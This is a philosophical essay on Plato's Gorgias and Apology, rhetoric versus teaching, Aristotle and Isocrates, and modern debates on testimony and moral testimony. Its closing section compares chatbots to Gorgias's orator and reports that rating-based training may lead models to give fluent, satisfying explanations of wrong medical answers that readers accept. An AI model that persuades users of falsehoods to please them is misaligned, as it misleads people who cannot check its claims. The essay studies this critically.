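In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates says he fears his accusers in court less than the people who have been telling Athenians for years that he studies things in the sky and makes the weaker argument the stronger (18b-c). These earlier accusers had the time that a courtroom speaker lacks, and they used it to spread a falsehood. They reached most of the jurors in childhood or youth, and nobody answered them.

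Socrates complains more than once that he has too little time to undo this (19a, 24a). After the guilty verdict, he says he is convinced that he never intentionally wronged anyone, but can't convince the jurors because he has talked with them only briefly. He thinks he would have succeeded if he had been given several days, as some other places allowed for capital trials (37a-b).

The *Apology* doesn't fit neatly with the *Gorgias*. In the *Gorgias*, a short speech can convince a jury but not teach it, while in the *Apology* a day is too short even to convince one. This is probably because the jurors in the *Apology* were already prejudiced. A speaker can quickly convince people of what they are ready to believe, but a defendant who first has to remove a belief they have held since childhood needs much longer. Socrates also doesn't claim that several days would have given the jurors knowledge.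 He wanted them to believe something about his intentions, and it is hard to see how any speech could let strangers know what those were.

One day did have a considerable effect, though. Socrates says that he had expected to lose by more, and that he would have been acquitted if thirty votes had changed, which is about six per cent of a jury of roughly five hundred (36a).

Earlier in the speech, Socrates refuses to weep or bring his children into court. He says that a defendant should not beg the juror for acquittal but should "inform and convince him" (35c). The Greek verb translated as "inform" is *didaskein*, the usual word for teaching, which is also used at *Gorgias* 455a in the denial that orators teach. If a defendant ought to teach the jury, it can't be hopeless to try.

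"Teach" may have a looser sense in the *Apology* than in the *Gorgias*. A defendant who tells the jurors where he was on the night of a theft "teaches" them in the loose sense of informing them. A few lines later, Socrates says that if he begged the jurors to break their oaths, he would be teaching them not to believe in the gods (35d). He thinks the gods exist, so he would be teaching a falsehood, which is impossible in the strict sense of the *Gorgias*. The passage is therefore weak evidence that he thought a jury could gain knowledge of what is just.

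It is good evidence that he saw a better and a worse way of addressing a crowd. The division at 454e does not capture this difference. If the jurors end up without knowledge, a defendant who sets out the facts and one who parades his crying children have both produced only conviction.

Socrates also expects instruction to work in private. He tells Meletus, one of his prosecutors, that if he has been corrupting the young without meaning to, Meletus should have taken him aside and instructed him, because the courts are for people who need punishment (26a). He says he would stop once someone told him. In private, a speaker has no water clock to limit him and only one hearer, who wants to learn. Jurors choosing between two hostile litigants have good reason to be wary of both.

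### Aristotle's reply

Aristotle, Plato's pupil, accepted that some audiences cannot learn from a speech. He opens his *Rhetoric* by calling rhetoric the counterpart of dialectic, the practice of arguing by question and answer from views that people accept. Later in the *Gorgias*, Socrates calls rhetoric the counterpart of pastry-cooking, because he thinks it aims to please people rather than to do them good (465b-d). Dow (2024), in *Aristotle on Rhetoric and Teaching*, reads Aristotle's opening lines as a brisk dismissal of that view. Aristotle observes that some people accuse and defend successfully by luck and others through practice. He says that it must be possible to study why they succeed, and that everyone would agree this is the job of an art.

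His reply to the point about teaching comes a little later (1355a24-29). Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. To speak from exact knowledge of a subject is to teach.
2. Some people cannot learn in this way.
3. So even a speaker with the most exact knowledge will not easily persuade them by speaking from it.
4. He can still persuade them by arguing from opinions they share.
5. So rhetoric is useful even to a speaker who has knowledge.

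Socrates and Gorgias had agreed on something close to step 2. Aristotle uses it to explain why people need rhetoric, whereas Socrates used it to show what orators fail to do. Aristotle also words it more cautiously, saying that *some* people cannot learn this way, and he doesn't mention the speaker's limited time.

He doesn't explain in this passage why they can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* (2002) offers three explanations that fit his other views. Ordinary citizens may be unable to follow the kind of argument that establishes knowledge. In a hostile setting, they have no reason to trust the speaker to be honest. And some of what they have to decide, such as whether to invade a neighbour's territory, may not allow exact knowledge. Longer speeches would help only with the first.

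If Aristotle is right, the doctor in Gorgias's contest has been using the wrong arguments. Voters who know no medicine will get little from an account of how fevers work, but they accept that a man who has cured many people will probably cure more, so the doctor can start from that. Plato allows for a similar idea in the *Phaedrus*, a later dialogue on speaking and love. Socrates imagines rhetoric protesting that she never told anyone to skip learning the truth, but that even someone who knows it can't convince people systematically without her (260d). He thinks this is fair only if rhetoric really is an art.

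Aristotle gives further reasons for learning rhetoric. He thinks what is true and just is naturally easier to argue for, so people who defend it and lose have their own poor speaking to blame. He also thinks a speaker who can argue both sides of a question will more quickly see what is wrong with an opponent's case. Plato's account of Socrates' trial is a difficult case for the first point, unless Socrates lost because he spoke badly.

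Aristotle answers the objection that people can misuse rhetoric by saying that they can misuse all good things, including strength, wealth and skill as a general, except virtue. Gorgias makes a similar argument about boxing. Aristotle can make it without contradicting himself because, unlike Gorgias, he doesn't promise that his pupils will learn to be just.

Aristotle does limit what counts as rhetoric. According to Dow, when Aristotle says that only *pisteis* belong to the art, he means proofs, things that *ought* to convince a listener, rather than states of conviction or whatever happens to persuade. Dow's evidence is Aristotle's complaint that earlier handbook writers have said almost nothing about the art, because they mostly explain how to arouse pity and anger or slander an opponent. Tears and slander do persuade juries, so the complaint makes sense only if a *pistis* has to be a real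 ground for the conclusion. Aristotle compares a speaker who works on jurors' anger or pity to a carpenter who bends his ruler before using it. A verdict from such jurors no longer shows whether the case was good.

Dow considers an objection that a follower of Gorgias could make, which is that Aristotle has changed the subject, since rhetoric as Gorgias sells it is the power to win. He replies that the two men disagree about more than the meaning of "rhetoric", because a city has to decide which kind of speaking to encourage, and Aristotle says that everyone thinks the laws should forbid speaking off the point. The Areopagus, an old and respected Athenian court, did forbid it.

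Aristotle's position is not entirely clear. He soon lists the hearers' emotions among the proper means of persuasion, along with the speaker's character and the argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia reports that scholars still disagree about what he meant to exclude. But unlike the argument at 454e, his account offers a way to distinguish jurors who have been convinced well from those who have been convinced badly, even when none of them has knowledge.

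### Teaching that begins with trust

Dow finds three differences between teaching and rhetoric in Aristotle. A teacher argues from the first principles of a science, while an orator argues from *endoxa*, reputable opinions held by everyone, by most people, or by the wise. Only a teacher has to know the subject. Socrates would have accepted both points. The third difference is more surprising: teaching works only if the pupil accepts the teacher's authority, while rhetoric can work on listeners who don't accept the orator's.

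An example from the *Eudemian Ethics* shows why. A teacher of medicine first defines health, then shows from the definition why each thing that produces health is good (1218b). The pupil can see from this reasoning why the conclusions hold. But the reasoning doesn't support the definition it starts from, and a beginner can't yet tell whether the definition is right. Dow concludes that the pupil has to accept the definition from the teacher.

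Dow's main evidence is a short clause in *Sophistical Refutations* (165b). Aristotle says there that teaching starts from the principles of the subject, not from the answerer's opinions, because "the learner must be convinced" or "the learner must trust", depending on the translation. Dow prefers the second. Starting from principles that the pupil may not hold would be an odd way to convince him, but it makes sense if he is willing to trust the teacher. In the *Topics* (159a), Aristotle also says that a learner should always grant what the teacher proposes, since nobody tries to teach a falsehood. This supports Dow's reading even if the clause remains uncertain.

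The *Topics* also explains why teaching fails with the general public. Aristotle says that when we meet ordinary people, we should argue from their own beliefs, not someone else's (101a). Dow takes "someone else's" to mean a teacher's. People who don't regard the speaker as their teacher won't accept his principles on his word, so he has to start from what they already believe.

This makes it harder to explain the division in the *Gorgias* by saying that convinced people trust a speaker while taught people see for themselves. Moss's account of *pistis* as trust and the child with the pebbles both suggest that explanation. But Aristotle says that the pupil must trust, and his verb, *pisteuein*, comes from the same root as *pistis*. An orator's audience, by contrast, can start from its own beliefs and follow an argument without trusting the speaker.

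The two pictures are easier to reconcile if we notice that their hearers take different things on trust. Aristotle's pupil trusts the teacher about the starting points, then works out for himself why the conclusions follow, while a juror who simply believes the prosecutor takes the conclusion itself on trust. Trust can therefore be a stage in learning without being its result. The pupil's trust may also be temporary, since Aristotle thinks dialectic can later help people grasp first principles. Rhetoric, for its part, can do without trust, but Aristotle says audiences more readily believe a speaker of good character, above all where opinions are divided and nothing exact is available (1356a).

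Arguing from people's own beliefs can also mislead them. Socrates' jurors already believed that he made the weaker argument the stronger. A prosecutor who reasoned perfectly from that belief would not have needed their trust, but would have led them further from the truth. Dow has a partial answer, because he thinks reputable opinions (*endoxa*) are not only popular but have some claim to be true, though they can still be false. He disagrees with Robin Smith, a translator of the *Topics*, who holds that *endoxa* are just things people think.

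Aristotle would call Socrates' method dialectic, not teaching, because Socrates draws his conclusions from Gorgias's admissions and, in the *Meno*, questions the slave about the slave's own answers. Socrates might have accepted that description, since he tells the jury in the *Apology* that he was never anyone's teacher (33a).

### Good judgement without a science

Isocrates, a rival of Plato who ran a successful school of public speaking in Athens, thought that the real obstacle was the subject itself and that nothing would ever remove it. In *Antidosis* (translated by George Norlin, 1929), a defence of his life's work in the form of a speech at an imaginary trial, he says that human beings cannot attain a science that would tell them for certain what to do or say. He therefore considers a man wise if his conjectures generally lead him to the best course (271).

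If this is right, orators are not alone in leaving their hearers without knowledge of what to do, and the useful comparison is between speakers with good judgement and those with bad. Plato might have had some sympathy with this view, since Socrates says in the *Meno* that a true opinion about the road to Larissa is as good a guide as knowledge.

In this passage, however, Isocrates asserts without argument that there is no such science. He also requires certainty, a standard so high that doctors would not count as having knowledge either. If he lowered the standard to include medicine, he would need another reason to exclude a person whose judgement about justice is as reliable as a good doctor's about fevers.

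Isocrates thinks that no art can make a depraved person just, but that wanting to speak well can make people better. An ambitious speaker will choose honourable causes, spend his time on noble examples, and take care of his reputation, because people find a man's life more persuasive than his words (Antidosis 274-278). The point about reputation is the weakest, because an honourable reputation helps a speaker whether or not he deserves it. Socrates had already described the orator as someone who seems to have what he lacks (Gorgias 459c).

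Aristotle suggests another way a city could decide well without teaching its citizens. In the *Politics* (1281a-b), he considers whether the many might judge better together than the few best people, even though none of them is outstanding individually. He compares their joint judgment to a shared feast, which can be better than a dinner one person pays for. In C. D. C. Reeve's translation, which the blog post *Strength in Numbers* (2022) reprints, he says the many are better judges of music and poetry because different people judge different parts and together they judge the whole.

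In the older version in *The Complete Aristotle*, Aristotle calls this principle "not free from difficulty" but says it seems to contain some truth. Part of the difficulty is that a shared feast is only better if the guests bring different dishes. A jury in a theft case gains if one member knows about silver and another remembers that there was no moon that night. If all five hundred are repeating what the prosecutor has just told them, their number adds nothing, as with Goldman's followers who believe whatever someone else believes. And since jurors didn't confer, the man who remembered that there was no moon could use that knowledge only in his own vote. The Assembly suited Aristotle's idea better, because any citizen could stand up and add what he knew.

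Socrates takes a much lower view of the many in the *Apology*. Meletus claims that every juror, councillor and member of the Assembly improves the young, and that Socrates alone corrupts them. Socrates answers that only a few trainers improve horses, while most people who handle them do harm (24e-25b). This doesn't refute Aristotle, who is talking about judging, not training. People who couldn't write a tragedy may still be able to tell a good one from a bad one. But Aristotle's idea doesn't show that the crowd has what Socrates would call knowledge, since there may be no single member who could explain why the verdict is right.

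### Whether Socrates leaves room for a good orator

Quintilian, a Roman teacher of rhetoric in the first century CE, complains in *Institutio Oratoria* (translated by H. E. Butler, 1920) that most critics know only a few badly chosen extracts from the *Gorgias* and so wrongly believe that Plato thought rhetoric was flattery. In his view, Plato condemned only the rhetoric of his own day and held that a true orator has to be just. He adds that Plato would hardly have written the *Apology*, or the funeral speech in the *Menexenus*, if he had despised oratory (2.15).

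Quintilian also objects to the philosopher Ariston, who defined oratory partly by its power to persuade "the people". He calls this an insult because it implies that oratory won't persuade the learned. Gorgias had conceded something very similar when he agreed that an orator would not be more convincing than a doctor to people who know about medicine.

The conference abstract *What Quintilian Wants Plato to Want* points out that Quintilian's own criticism applies to his use of the dialogue. He says that the discussion with Gorgias ends with the conclusion that the orator must be just, but at 460c this is a step in Socrates' argument that Gorgias has contradicted himself. Quintilian also says that Gorgias makes no reply, though in Plato's text Gorgias says yes. A better passage for Quintilian's purpose is 508c, where Socrates repeats the claim in his discussion with Callicles.

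The strongest evidence for a good kind of oratory comes from Socrates' exchange with Callicles. Callicles says that some speakers care about the citizens. Socrates replies that if there are two kinds of oratory, one is flattery and the other is noble, because it tries to make the citizens' souls as good as possible whether or not they enjoy hearing it. He adds that Callicles has never seen this noble kind (503a-b). He then describes a good and skilful orator who always considers how to bring justice and self-control into the souls of his fellow citizens (504d-e).

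Olympiodorus, a Platonist who taught in Alexandria in the sixth century CE, concluded that Socrates approves of a purified kind of public speaking. Terence Irwin, a modern translator of the dialogue, takes the description at 504d-e to sketch a political arrangement that Plato sets out more fully in the *Republic*. On both readings, Socrates objects to orators' aims rather than to public speaking itself.

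In *What Is True Rhetoric in Plato's Gorgias?*, Dow argues that Socrates rejects public speaking altogether, with a few strange exceptions, such as prosecuting oneself to receive a deserved punishment (480b-d). He points out that Callicles introduced the idea of a good kind of oratory, and that Socrates defines it to show that nobody has ever practised it. Socrates reaches this conclusion at 516e-517a, where he decides that even Pericles and Themistocles were not good statesmen. Soon afterwards, he says that he may be the only living Athenian who practises true politics (521d), by which Dow takes him to mean his private philosophical conversations. The dialogue also presents the reader with a choice between a life of public speaking and a life of philosophy (500c), which Dow thinks would make little sense if Socrates were recommending a better sort of public speaking.

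The ancient evidence is divided on whether the *Gorgias* allows for a good rhetoric. Dow can cite Cicero, who lists Socrates among the opponents of oratory, and Aristotle, who responds to Socrates' attack in the *Rhetoric* and never mentions a good rhetoric in the *Gorgias*. Quintilian, like Olympiodorus, thinks the dialogue does allow for one.

Dow has the stronger case about how Socrates chose to live, since Socrates was public-spirited and still stayed away from the Assembly. It is harder to show that Socrates thought good public speaking was impossible. Dow admits that a lack of past examples doesn't prove this, but he thinks Socrates drew that conclusion anyway. In the *Apology*, Plato has Socrates give a different reason for staying away, that anyone who honestly opposes a crowd will get himself killed (31e-32a). That makes public speaking dangerous and perhaps futile, but not bad in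 itself. Socrates also tells the jury that an orator's virtue is to speak the truth, and that if this is what his accusers mean by a clever speaker, he is an orator, though not of their kind (17b-18a). Dow rightly treats the trial as an exception to Socrates' usual policy, but Socrates did try there to speak honestly to five hundred people, and by his own count he came within thirty votes of acquittal.

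The passage at 517a is awkward for both sides. Socrates says that the great statesmen of the past can't have used the genuine art of rhetoric, or the Athenians would not have thrown them out. This suggests that he has in mind a real art that would work on a crowd. But the Athenians put Socrates to death, which makes it hard to identify that art with his own conversations, as Dow is inclined to do. Dow could answer that Socrates never had charge of the city, so the test doesn't apply to him.

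Plato gives oratory a smaller role in the later *Statesman*, where it serves a ruler who knows what is best and the orator persuades the people of it (304a-e). Dow compares this with Gorgias's visits to his brother's patients, where the orator also worked for someone who had the knowledge he lacked.

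## Whether trusting an expert can give knowledge

Gorgias's bedside visits make it harder to separate teaching from merely convincing. A patient he persuaded came to believe that an operation would help, and the advice came from a doctor who knew. By Socrates' standard the patient had learnt nothing, since he couldn't have explained why the operation would work. But if the doctor was right, many people would say the patient now knew it would help, because he had it on good authority.

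People learn most of what they know, including their own dates of birth and the distance to the moon, from what others say or write. Philosophers call this source of belief or knowledge testimony. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, reports that most philosophers accept it as an important source of knowledge and argue mainly about how and when it works. He quotes David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who called reasoning from testimony "necessary to human life".

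Three hypothetical patients have throat infections that penicillin will cure. Nora sees a competent doctor, who examines her and says that penicillin will cure her, without saying why. Ben sees a quack who draws drug names out of a hat and today happens to draw penicillin. Clara's doctor is as good as Nora's and also explains that bacteria are causing the infection and that penicillin stops them from building their cell walls properly, so they burst. The doctor adds that human cells have no such walls, so the drug does not affect them.

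All three now have the same true belief. Ben clearly doesn't know that penicillin will cure him, and Clara, if she has followed the explanation, seems to know it and to understand why. Nora is the difficult case for Socrates. Her belief is true, which is all the test at 454d requires.

If Nora knows what her doctor told her, part of Socrates' argument has to change. Perhaps her doctor taught her in one sentence, but then the short time (455a) would not stop anyone from teaching a jury. Or perhaps she gained knowledge without being taught, and then Socrates left out a third outcome, knowledge without understanding. Plato would probably have resisted both suggestions. The flute-maker in the *Republic* is in much the same position as Nora, and Socrates credits him only with correct conviction.

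### Reasons for trusting a speaker

Philosophers who think Nora can know disagree about what she needs besides the doctor's word. Reductionism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* traces back to Hume, holds that she needs positive reasons to think the doctor reliable, and that those reasons can't ultimately rest on testimony. It gets its name from reducing trust in testimony to perception, memory and inference. Nora hears what the doctor says, remembers that the doctor's advice worked last year, and infers that it will probably work again. The main argument for reductionism is that without this requirement, people could reasonably believe any anonymous blogger they had no particular reason to doubt.

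Some reductionists require reasons to think that testimony *in general* is reliable. C. A. J. Coady objected that nobody could collect such reasons. We would have to check a vast number of reports about history, medicine and other subjects for ourselves, but we usually check one person's report by asking another. Other reductionists require only reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. Nora can meet this requirement more easily, but it still seems too strict for a traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel, or a three-year-old who believes her parents.

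Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume's, defended the opposite view, and Coady developed it. They held that we have a right to believe what people tell us unless we have reason to doubt it. Reid argued that we may trust speakers without first proving them reliable, just as we trust our senses, because people naturally tend to tell the truth, to believe what they hear, and to have some sense of whom not to trust.

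The American philosopher Jennifer Lackey gives a strange but effective counterexample. Someone finds a notebook, dropped by aliens, that seems to be in English and to report that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. He has no reason to doubt the report, but it would be foolish to believe it, because he has no idea whether aliens tell the truth or whether their words mean what ours do.

On Reid's view, Nora can know even if she moved to the town yesterday and has never met the doctor. On Hume's view, whether she can know depends on what other evidence she has. Clara may be slightly better off, because a sensible explanation is some evidence of competence, though a quack with a convincing explanation could seem just as competent.

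Neither view alone explains what is wrong with Ben's belief. Suppose the quack has a tidy office and has been lucky with Ben twice before. Ben then has as much reason for trust as Nora and no more cause for doubt. Both views are mainly about when it is reasonable to believe a speaker, and Ben is being reasonable. He fails to know because the quack would have sounded just as sure about a useless drug. Lackey's own theory allows for this because it also requires the speaker to be reliable in fact. The hearer still needs some reason for trust, though a weaker one than Hume's followers usually require.

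A more recent theory, the "assurance view", is close to the older meaning of *pistis*, a pledge. On this view, a speaker who tells us something gives us evidence and also guarantees that it is true, and her guarantee is part of what entitles us to believe her. Lackey objects that an eavesdropper receives no guarantee but can be in just as good a position to know. If another patient hears Nora's doctor through the door, and knows as much about the doctor as Nora does, it is hard to see what he lacks. The quack's guarantee also doesn't help Ben, however sincerely he gives it.

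### A teacher who does not believe her own lesson

Nora and Ben seem to differ because her doctor had knowledge to pass on and his quack had none. Many philosophers have generalised this into a "transmission view", on which a hearer can get knowledge from a speaker's word only if the speaker has it. They also hold that if the speaker has it, a hearer who believes her on her word, without having reason to doubt it, gets it too. Supporters compare testimony to memory, since nobody can remember what they never knew.

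Lackey uses her best-known case to attack the first claim. Carter and Nickel quote it in full in *On Testimony and Transmission*. Stella, a devout creationist, teaches nine- and ten-year-olds. She admits that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her and says that her belief rests on faith. But she thinks a teacher should present whatever the evidence best supports, so she consults reliable books, prepares careful notes and tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children believe her, and they seem to know that humans evolved this way, although Stella doesn't know it because she doesn't believe it.

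Paul Faulkner, who defends a version of the transmission view, replies that somebody earlier in the chain knew. Stella took her lesson from biologists, so their knowledge reached the children through her even though she didn't share it. This is a reasonable reply to the original case, but Carter and Nickel construct another case that avoids it. Three religious physicists expect an experiment to show that a certain particle does not exist, because its existence would refute a tenet of their faith. One observes the particle and writes up the result. The other two review the paper, repeat the experiment and confirm the finding. None of the three gives up the tenet, so none believes the result. Stella reads the published paper and chooses to teach it in an optional physics course. Her pupils seem to learn that the particle exists, even though nobody earlier in the chain knew it.

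The example is contrived, but Faulkner's principle allows no exceptions, so one possible case would be enough to refute it. Some philosophers would still deny that the pupils know. Robert Audi argued that in similar cases, a teacher's word alone is too unsafe a basis for knowledge if she would teach whatever the school required, true or false. If the pupils also have reason to think the school teaches only truths, their knowledge doesn't come from testimony alone. Carter and Nickel made the course optional partly to answer him.

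Jäger and Shackel (2025), in *Testimonial Authority and Knowledge Transmission*, describe the debate over such examples as "in limbo" and attack both claims of the transmission view with probability theory instead. Let *h* be the claim that penicillin will cure Nora. How confident she should be after hearing the doctor say so depends on two ratios:

P(h | doctor says h) = 1 ÷ (1 + b × x)

Here b is P(not h) ÷ P(h), which measures how doubtful Nora was about h beforehand. x is P(doctor says h | not h) ÷ P(doctor says h | h), or how likely the doctor is to say h when it is false compared with when it is true.

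Suppose knowledge requires at least 90 per cent confidence, and Nora thinks the doctor is nine times as likely to recommend penicillin when it will work as when it won't. Then x is 1/9. If she started out undecided, b is 1, and she should end up at 90 per cent, which is just enough. If she started out thinking penicillin had only a one in ten chance of working, b is 9, and she should end up at 50 per cent. The doctor has the same knowledge and gives the same advice in both cases, but if Nora starts out doubtful and reasons correctly, she doesn't come to know that penicillin will work.

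A hesitant doctor who is only 85 per cent sure doesn't know by this measure. But if Nora was already 80 per cent sure, and thinks such a doctor is four times as likely to say this when it is true as when it is false, she should end up about 94 per cent sure. She can then know something that her doctor doesn't, provided she meets the other conditions for knowledge.

A defender of the transmission view could answer that any good grounds Nora had for her initial doubt already count as a reason not to believe the doctor, and that the view makes an exception for such reasons. But that reply doesn't help with the hesitant doctor. Lackey concludes that what matters is whether a speaker's words are reliable, not what the speaker believes. Jäger and Shackel, however, think the speaker's state of mind still matters, because hearers respond to how confident a speaker is.

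If Lackey is right, listeners may be able to gain knowledge from an orator who doesn't know his subject. Gorgias is a little like Stella when he urges a patient to follow his brother's prescription, while the orator who takes the doctor's job is more like Ben's quack.

Another of Lackey's examples, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fits the orator's audience better. Quinn is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes everything Kevin says. Kevin knows that he is moving to Brooklyn and tells Quinn so. Lackey denies that Quinn then knows it too, because he would have believed Kevin even with overwhelming evidence that Kevin was lying. An audience as spellbound as Quinn would gain no knowledge even from an orator who knew his subject.

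### Handing over facts and handing over understanding

A follower of Plato could insist that Nora doesn't know. In a passage that Longworth quotes, Bernard Williams claimed that someone who believes a theorem only because an authority told him it was true doesn't know it. But if the same rule applied to everything, and not just to mathematics, people wouldn't know their own birthdays.

It is more promising to grant that Nora has knowledge and say that Socrates was concerned with something better. This fits Burnyeat's suggestion that what Plato calls knowledge is closer to understanding. Nora knows *that* penicillin will cure her, but only Clara understands *why*. In the *Republic*, Socrates says that education turns people to look in the right direction, rather than putting knowledge into their souls like sight into blind eyes (518b-d). A doctor can tell Nora a fact, but Clara has to see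 for herself how the broken cell walls lead to the cure.

The true-or-false test at 454d still works with this change, because nobody can understand why penicillin cures an infection that it doesn't cure. But "conviction without understanding" now describes both Nora and Ben, and the difference between them matters a great deal to anyone choosing a doctor.

Many modern philosophers agree that testimony can't pass on understanding the way it passes on knowledge. In an example from Duncan Pritchard, a man tells his small son that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The boy now knows that the wiring caused the fire, but he has no idea how wiring could start one, so he doesn't understand why the house burned down.

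In *Understanding and Testimony*, Hazlett rejects several arguments for the view that people cannot gain understanding by taking someone's word. One is that understanding is an achievement and accepting someone's word is not. Hazlett replies that understanding can be effortless. Someone who comes home to a shredded pillow and a dog chewing on a scrap of it understands at once what happened. Accepting testimony can also be hard work, for example when a specialist is difficult to follow. Another argument is that understanding consists of abilities, which people acquire only by practice. Hazlett thinks the abilities result from understanding and are not part of it, and he doubts that they always need practice. The cook Jacques Pépin teaches people to test whether meat is done by checking whether it feels like the muscle below their thumb, and they can do it the first time.

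Hazlett's most useful point for the *Gorgias* is that telling and explaining are different. Philosophers often picture testimony as telling, where one person states a fact and another believes it, which is roughly what happened to Nora. But speakers also explain things through comparisons, stories, and answers to questions, and Hazlett thinks a hearer can come to share a speaker's understanding this way.

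The dispute is still open. In the lecture slides *Can Understanding Be Transmitted by Testimony?*, Tanigawa (2025) accepts many of the objections but still distinguishes knowledge from understanding. Knowledge needs a reliable link to the truth, which a hearer can get from a reliable speaker. For understanding, the belief must make sense to the hearer, and that depends on what the hearer already knows and can work out. Walters (2025), in *Transmitting Understanding*, argues that understanding can be transmitted, and compares this to the way culture spreads, with the hearer's critical vigilance coming later. This seems rather like Aristotle's view that a pupil has to trust the teacher first.

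Much of this disagreement is about the word "transmit". Socrates says that arithmetic teachers persuade their pupils, so he has no reason to deny that speech can produce understanding. He needs only the weaker claim that hearing and believing a statement isn't enough to produce understanding. Tanigawa's point supports that claim and shows why the same explanation can have different results. If Clara had never heard of cells, her doctor's account would have given her an extra fact that she couldn't connect to anything, as the burnt-out house did for Pritchard's boy.

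### Taking someone's word about right and wrong

Socrates and Gorgias were discussing speeches about what is just and unjust, where trusting an expert seems more questionable than it does in medicine. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, starts with a person who wonders whether it is acceptable to eat meat. Most people see nothing wrong with her trusting a friend about whether animals can suffer. But it seems odd for her to accept the friend's answer about whether eating them is wrong, and act on it, without hearing any reasons.

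Hills doesn't explain this by denying that there is moral knowledge, or that people can get it from others. She thinks that the person who simply accepts the answer may know that eating meat is wrong but still lacks moral understanding. Suppose a killing was justified because the dead man was about to stab someone. On Hills's account, a juror who understands why it was justified believes that it was, and for that reason, and has six abilities. In suitable circumstances the juror can:

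1. follow someone else's explanation of why it was justified;
2. explain this in his own words;
3. conclude that the killing was justified, or probably was, from the fact that the man was about to stab someone;
4. draw the right conclusion in a similar but different case;
5. give the right reason when told only that the killing was justified;
6. do the same in a similar but different case.

The fourth and sixth abilities are the hardest to get from a speech. A juror who has only memorised the first verdict may acquit again in the next case, even if the attacker had dropped his knife and was running away. Clara can pass a similar test in medicine. If she later catches a cold and learns that viruses have no cell walls, she can work out that penicillin won't help. Nora can't work this out, although her belief about her throat was as correct as Clara's.

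Hills thinks moral understanding also matters for how people act. She takes Kant's example of two shopkeepers who both give the right change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest, and imagines another who does it only because somebody said it was right. He does the right thing and may mean well, but he isn't responding to the reasons that make it right. Nora doesn't have this problem, because she loses nothing as a patient by taking penicillin without knowing how it works.

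This gives Socrates a stronger case about justice than about health. A city might accept a correct verdict on a fever from people who merely trust their doctor, but reasonably want jurors who can see for themselves why an act was wrong. Hills allows, however, that children may trust moral testimony, and so may adults with good reason to distrust their own judgement. She discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. Jones thinks he should take the word of women who can recognise it.

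*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa 2012) argues that there is nothing specially wrong with relying on others about morality. A couple planning their wedding may ask a friend whether it would be fair to expect more money from the richer set of parents, because they suspect that self-interest is distorting their own judgement. A doctor may ask a colleague to read a friend's X-ray for the same reason. Relying on testimony does sometimes seem shocking, as when a man beside a lake has to telephone someone to learn whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child. Sliwa argues that this disturbs us because he didn't already know.

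Sliwa's most direct objection to Hills is that a speaker can also tell us *why* something is wrong. If a friend says that a remark was wrong because it was cruel, we can take her word for both the judgment and the reason. This shows that a hearer can get a reason from testimony, but not that he can use it. Pritchard's boy also heard the reason for the fire. Someone who accepts that one remark was cruel may have no idea whether the next one is. Sliwa argues more convincingly that testimony may still be a necessary step towards understanding, as textbooks and lectures are in physics, so its limits are no reason to avoid it. A person who keeps asking a friend which remarks are cruel may eventually learn to tell.

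Hills's later paper *Moral testimony* (2019) distinguishes two methods of teaching. "Transmission" is ordinary learning from testimony and gives second-hand knowledge, while "propagation" gives first-hand knowledge. This is close to the contrast between what Nora's doctor did and what Clara's did. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* similarly distinguishes deferring to a speaker from cooperating with one, and argues that cooperation can give moral understanding. Socrates' conversations would be a natural example of cooperation, unlike a speech to a silent jury.

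*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* objects to the six abilities themselves, arguing that Hills's account is too narrow because it leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. It treats moral understanding instead as the ability to know right from wrong. A juror who has been a victim of violence might recognise a threat that others miss, but be unable to explain how he knew. By Hills's list, he would understand less than a fluent juror who had noticed nothing. If that seems wrong, the ability to explain is a poor measure of moral understanding, and Hills's list may favour people who talk well.

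### When the speakers contradict each other

On both Hume's view and Reid's, a hearer can't gain knowledge from a speaker while he has a good, unanswered reason to think the speaker wrong. Nora heard one doctor and had no such reason, but an Athenian juror heard two litigants contradict each other, which gave him a reason to doubt each of them.

Sliwa accepts that a person who asks a friend whether eating meat is wrong can't settle the question by believing the answer, because other equally sensible friends would have told her the opposite. Sliwa compares her to the owner of a painting that some experts attribute to Monet and others call a fake. He can't learn which it is by picking an expert, unless he can tell who is right. So even Sliwa, who defends moral testimony, gives jurors little hope of learning what is just by taking a litigant's word for it. This supports Socrates' view of the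 courts without relying on the water clock or denying that Nora knows.

If trusting an expert can give knowledge, Gorgias's orator is more dangerous than he claims to be, because he can take away people's knowledge without convincing them. Suppose a doctor tells the Assembly that a fever is spreading from a certain well. Citizens who trust her with good reason could come to know this from her word alone. Then an orator says, with equal assurance, that the well is harmless. Citizens who have independent grounds for preferring the doctor, such as her past cures, may still know that she is right. The others may go on believing her and even vote to close the well, but they no longer know that she is right.

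## AI explanations that convince people who cannot check them

Anyone can now ask a large language model a medical question. These models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer in ordinary prose and will explain any answer on request. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll from the same year in which 32 per cent of American adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Most of them presumably lacked the medical knowledge to check the answers, like the crowd that Gorgias expected to win over.

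The comparison with the *Gorgias* already appears in the philosophical literature on GPT-4, an earlier language model, along with the complaint that such systems imitate reasoned speech without having reasons for what they produce. That complaint is about how the systems work, but a patient also needs to know whether the answer is right. A system that only imitated reasoning might still be right more often than the patient's friends.

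### How far an AI resembles the orator

Suppose a man with a cold asks a chatbot whether penicillin will help. The chatbot says yes and convinces him with a fluent paragraph about how penicillin destroys germs. Penicillin doesn't work on colds, so the chatbot is wrong and the man now believes something false. The chatbot's success is close to the orator's at 459b-c.

A chatbot is only loosely comparable to Gorgias's orator, who has learnt no medicine. A chatbot that is wrong about colds may be right about most illnesses, which is a good reason to trust it but also makes its mistakes harder to spot. The orator also wants the job of public physician. A chatbot can be convincing without wanting anything, because developers train it partly on people's ratings of its answers, and people tend to rate satisfying answers highly. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) suggest in *Evaluating the False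 Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that this training helps explain why readers accept explanations of wrong answers.

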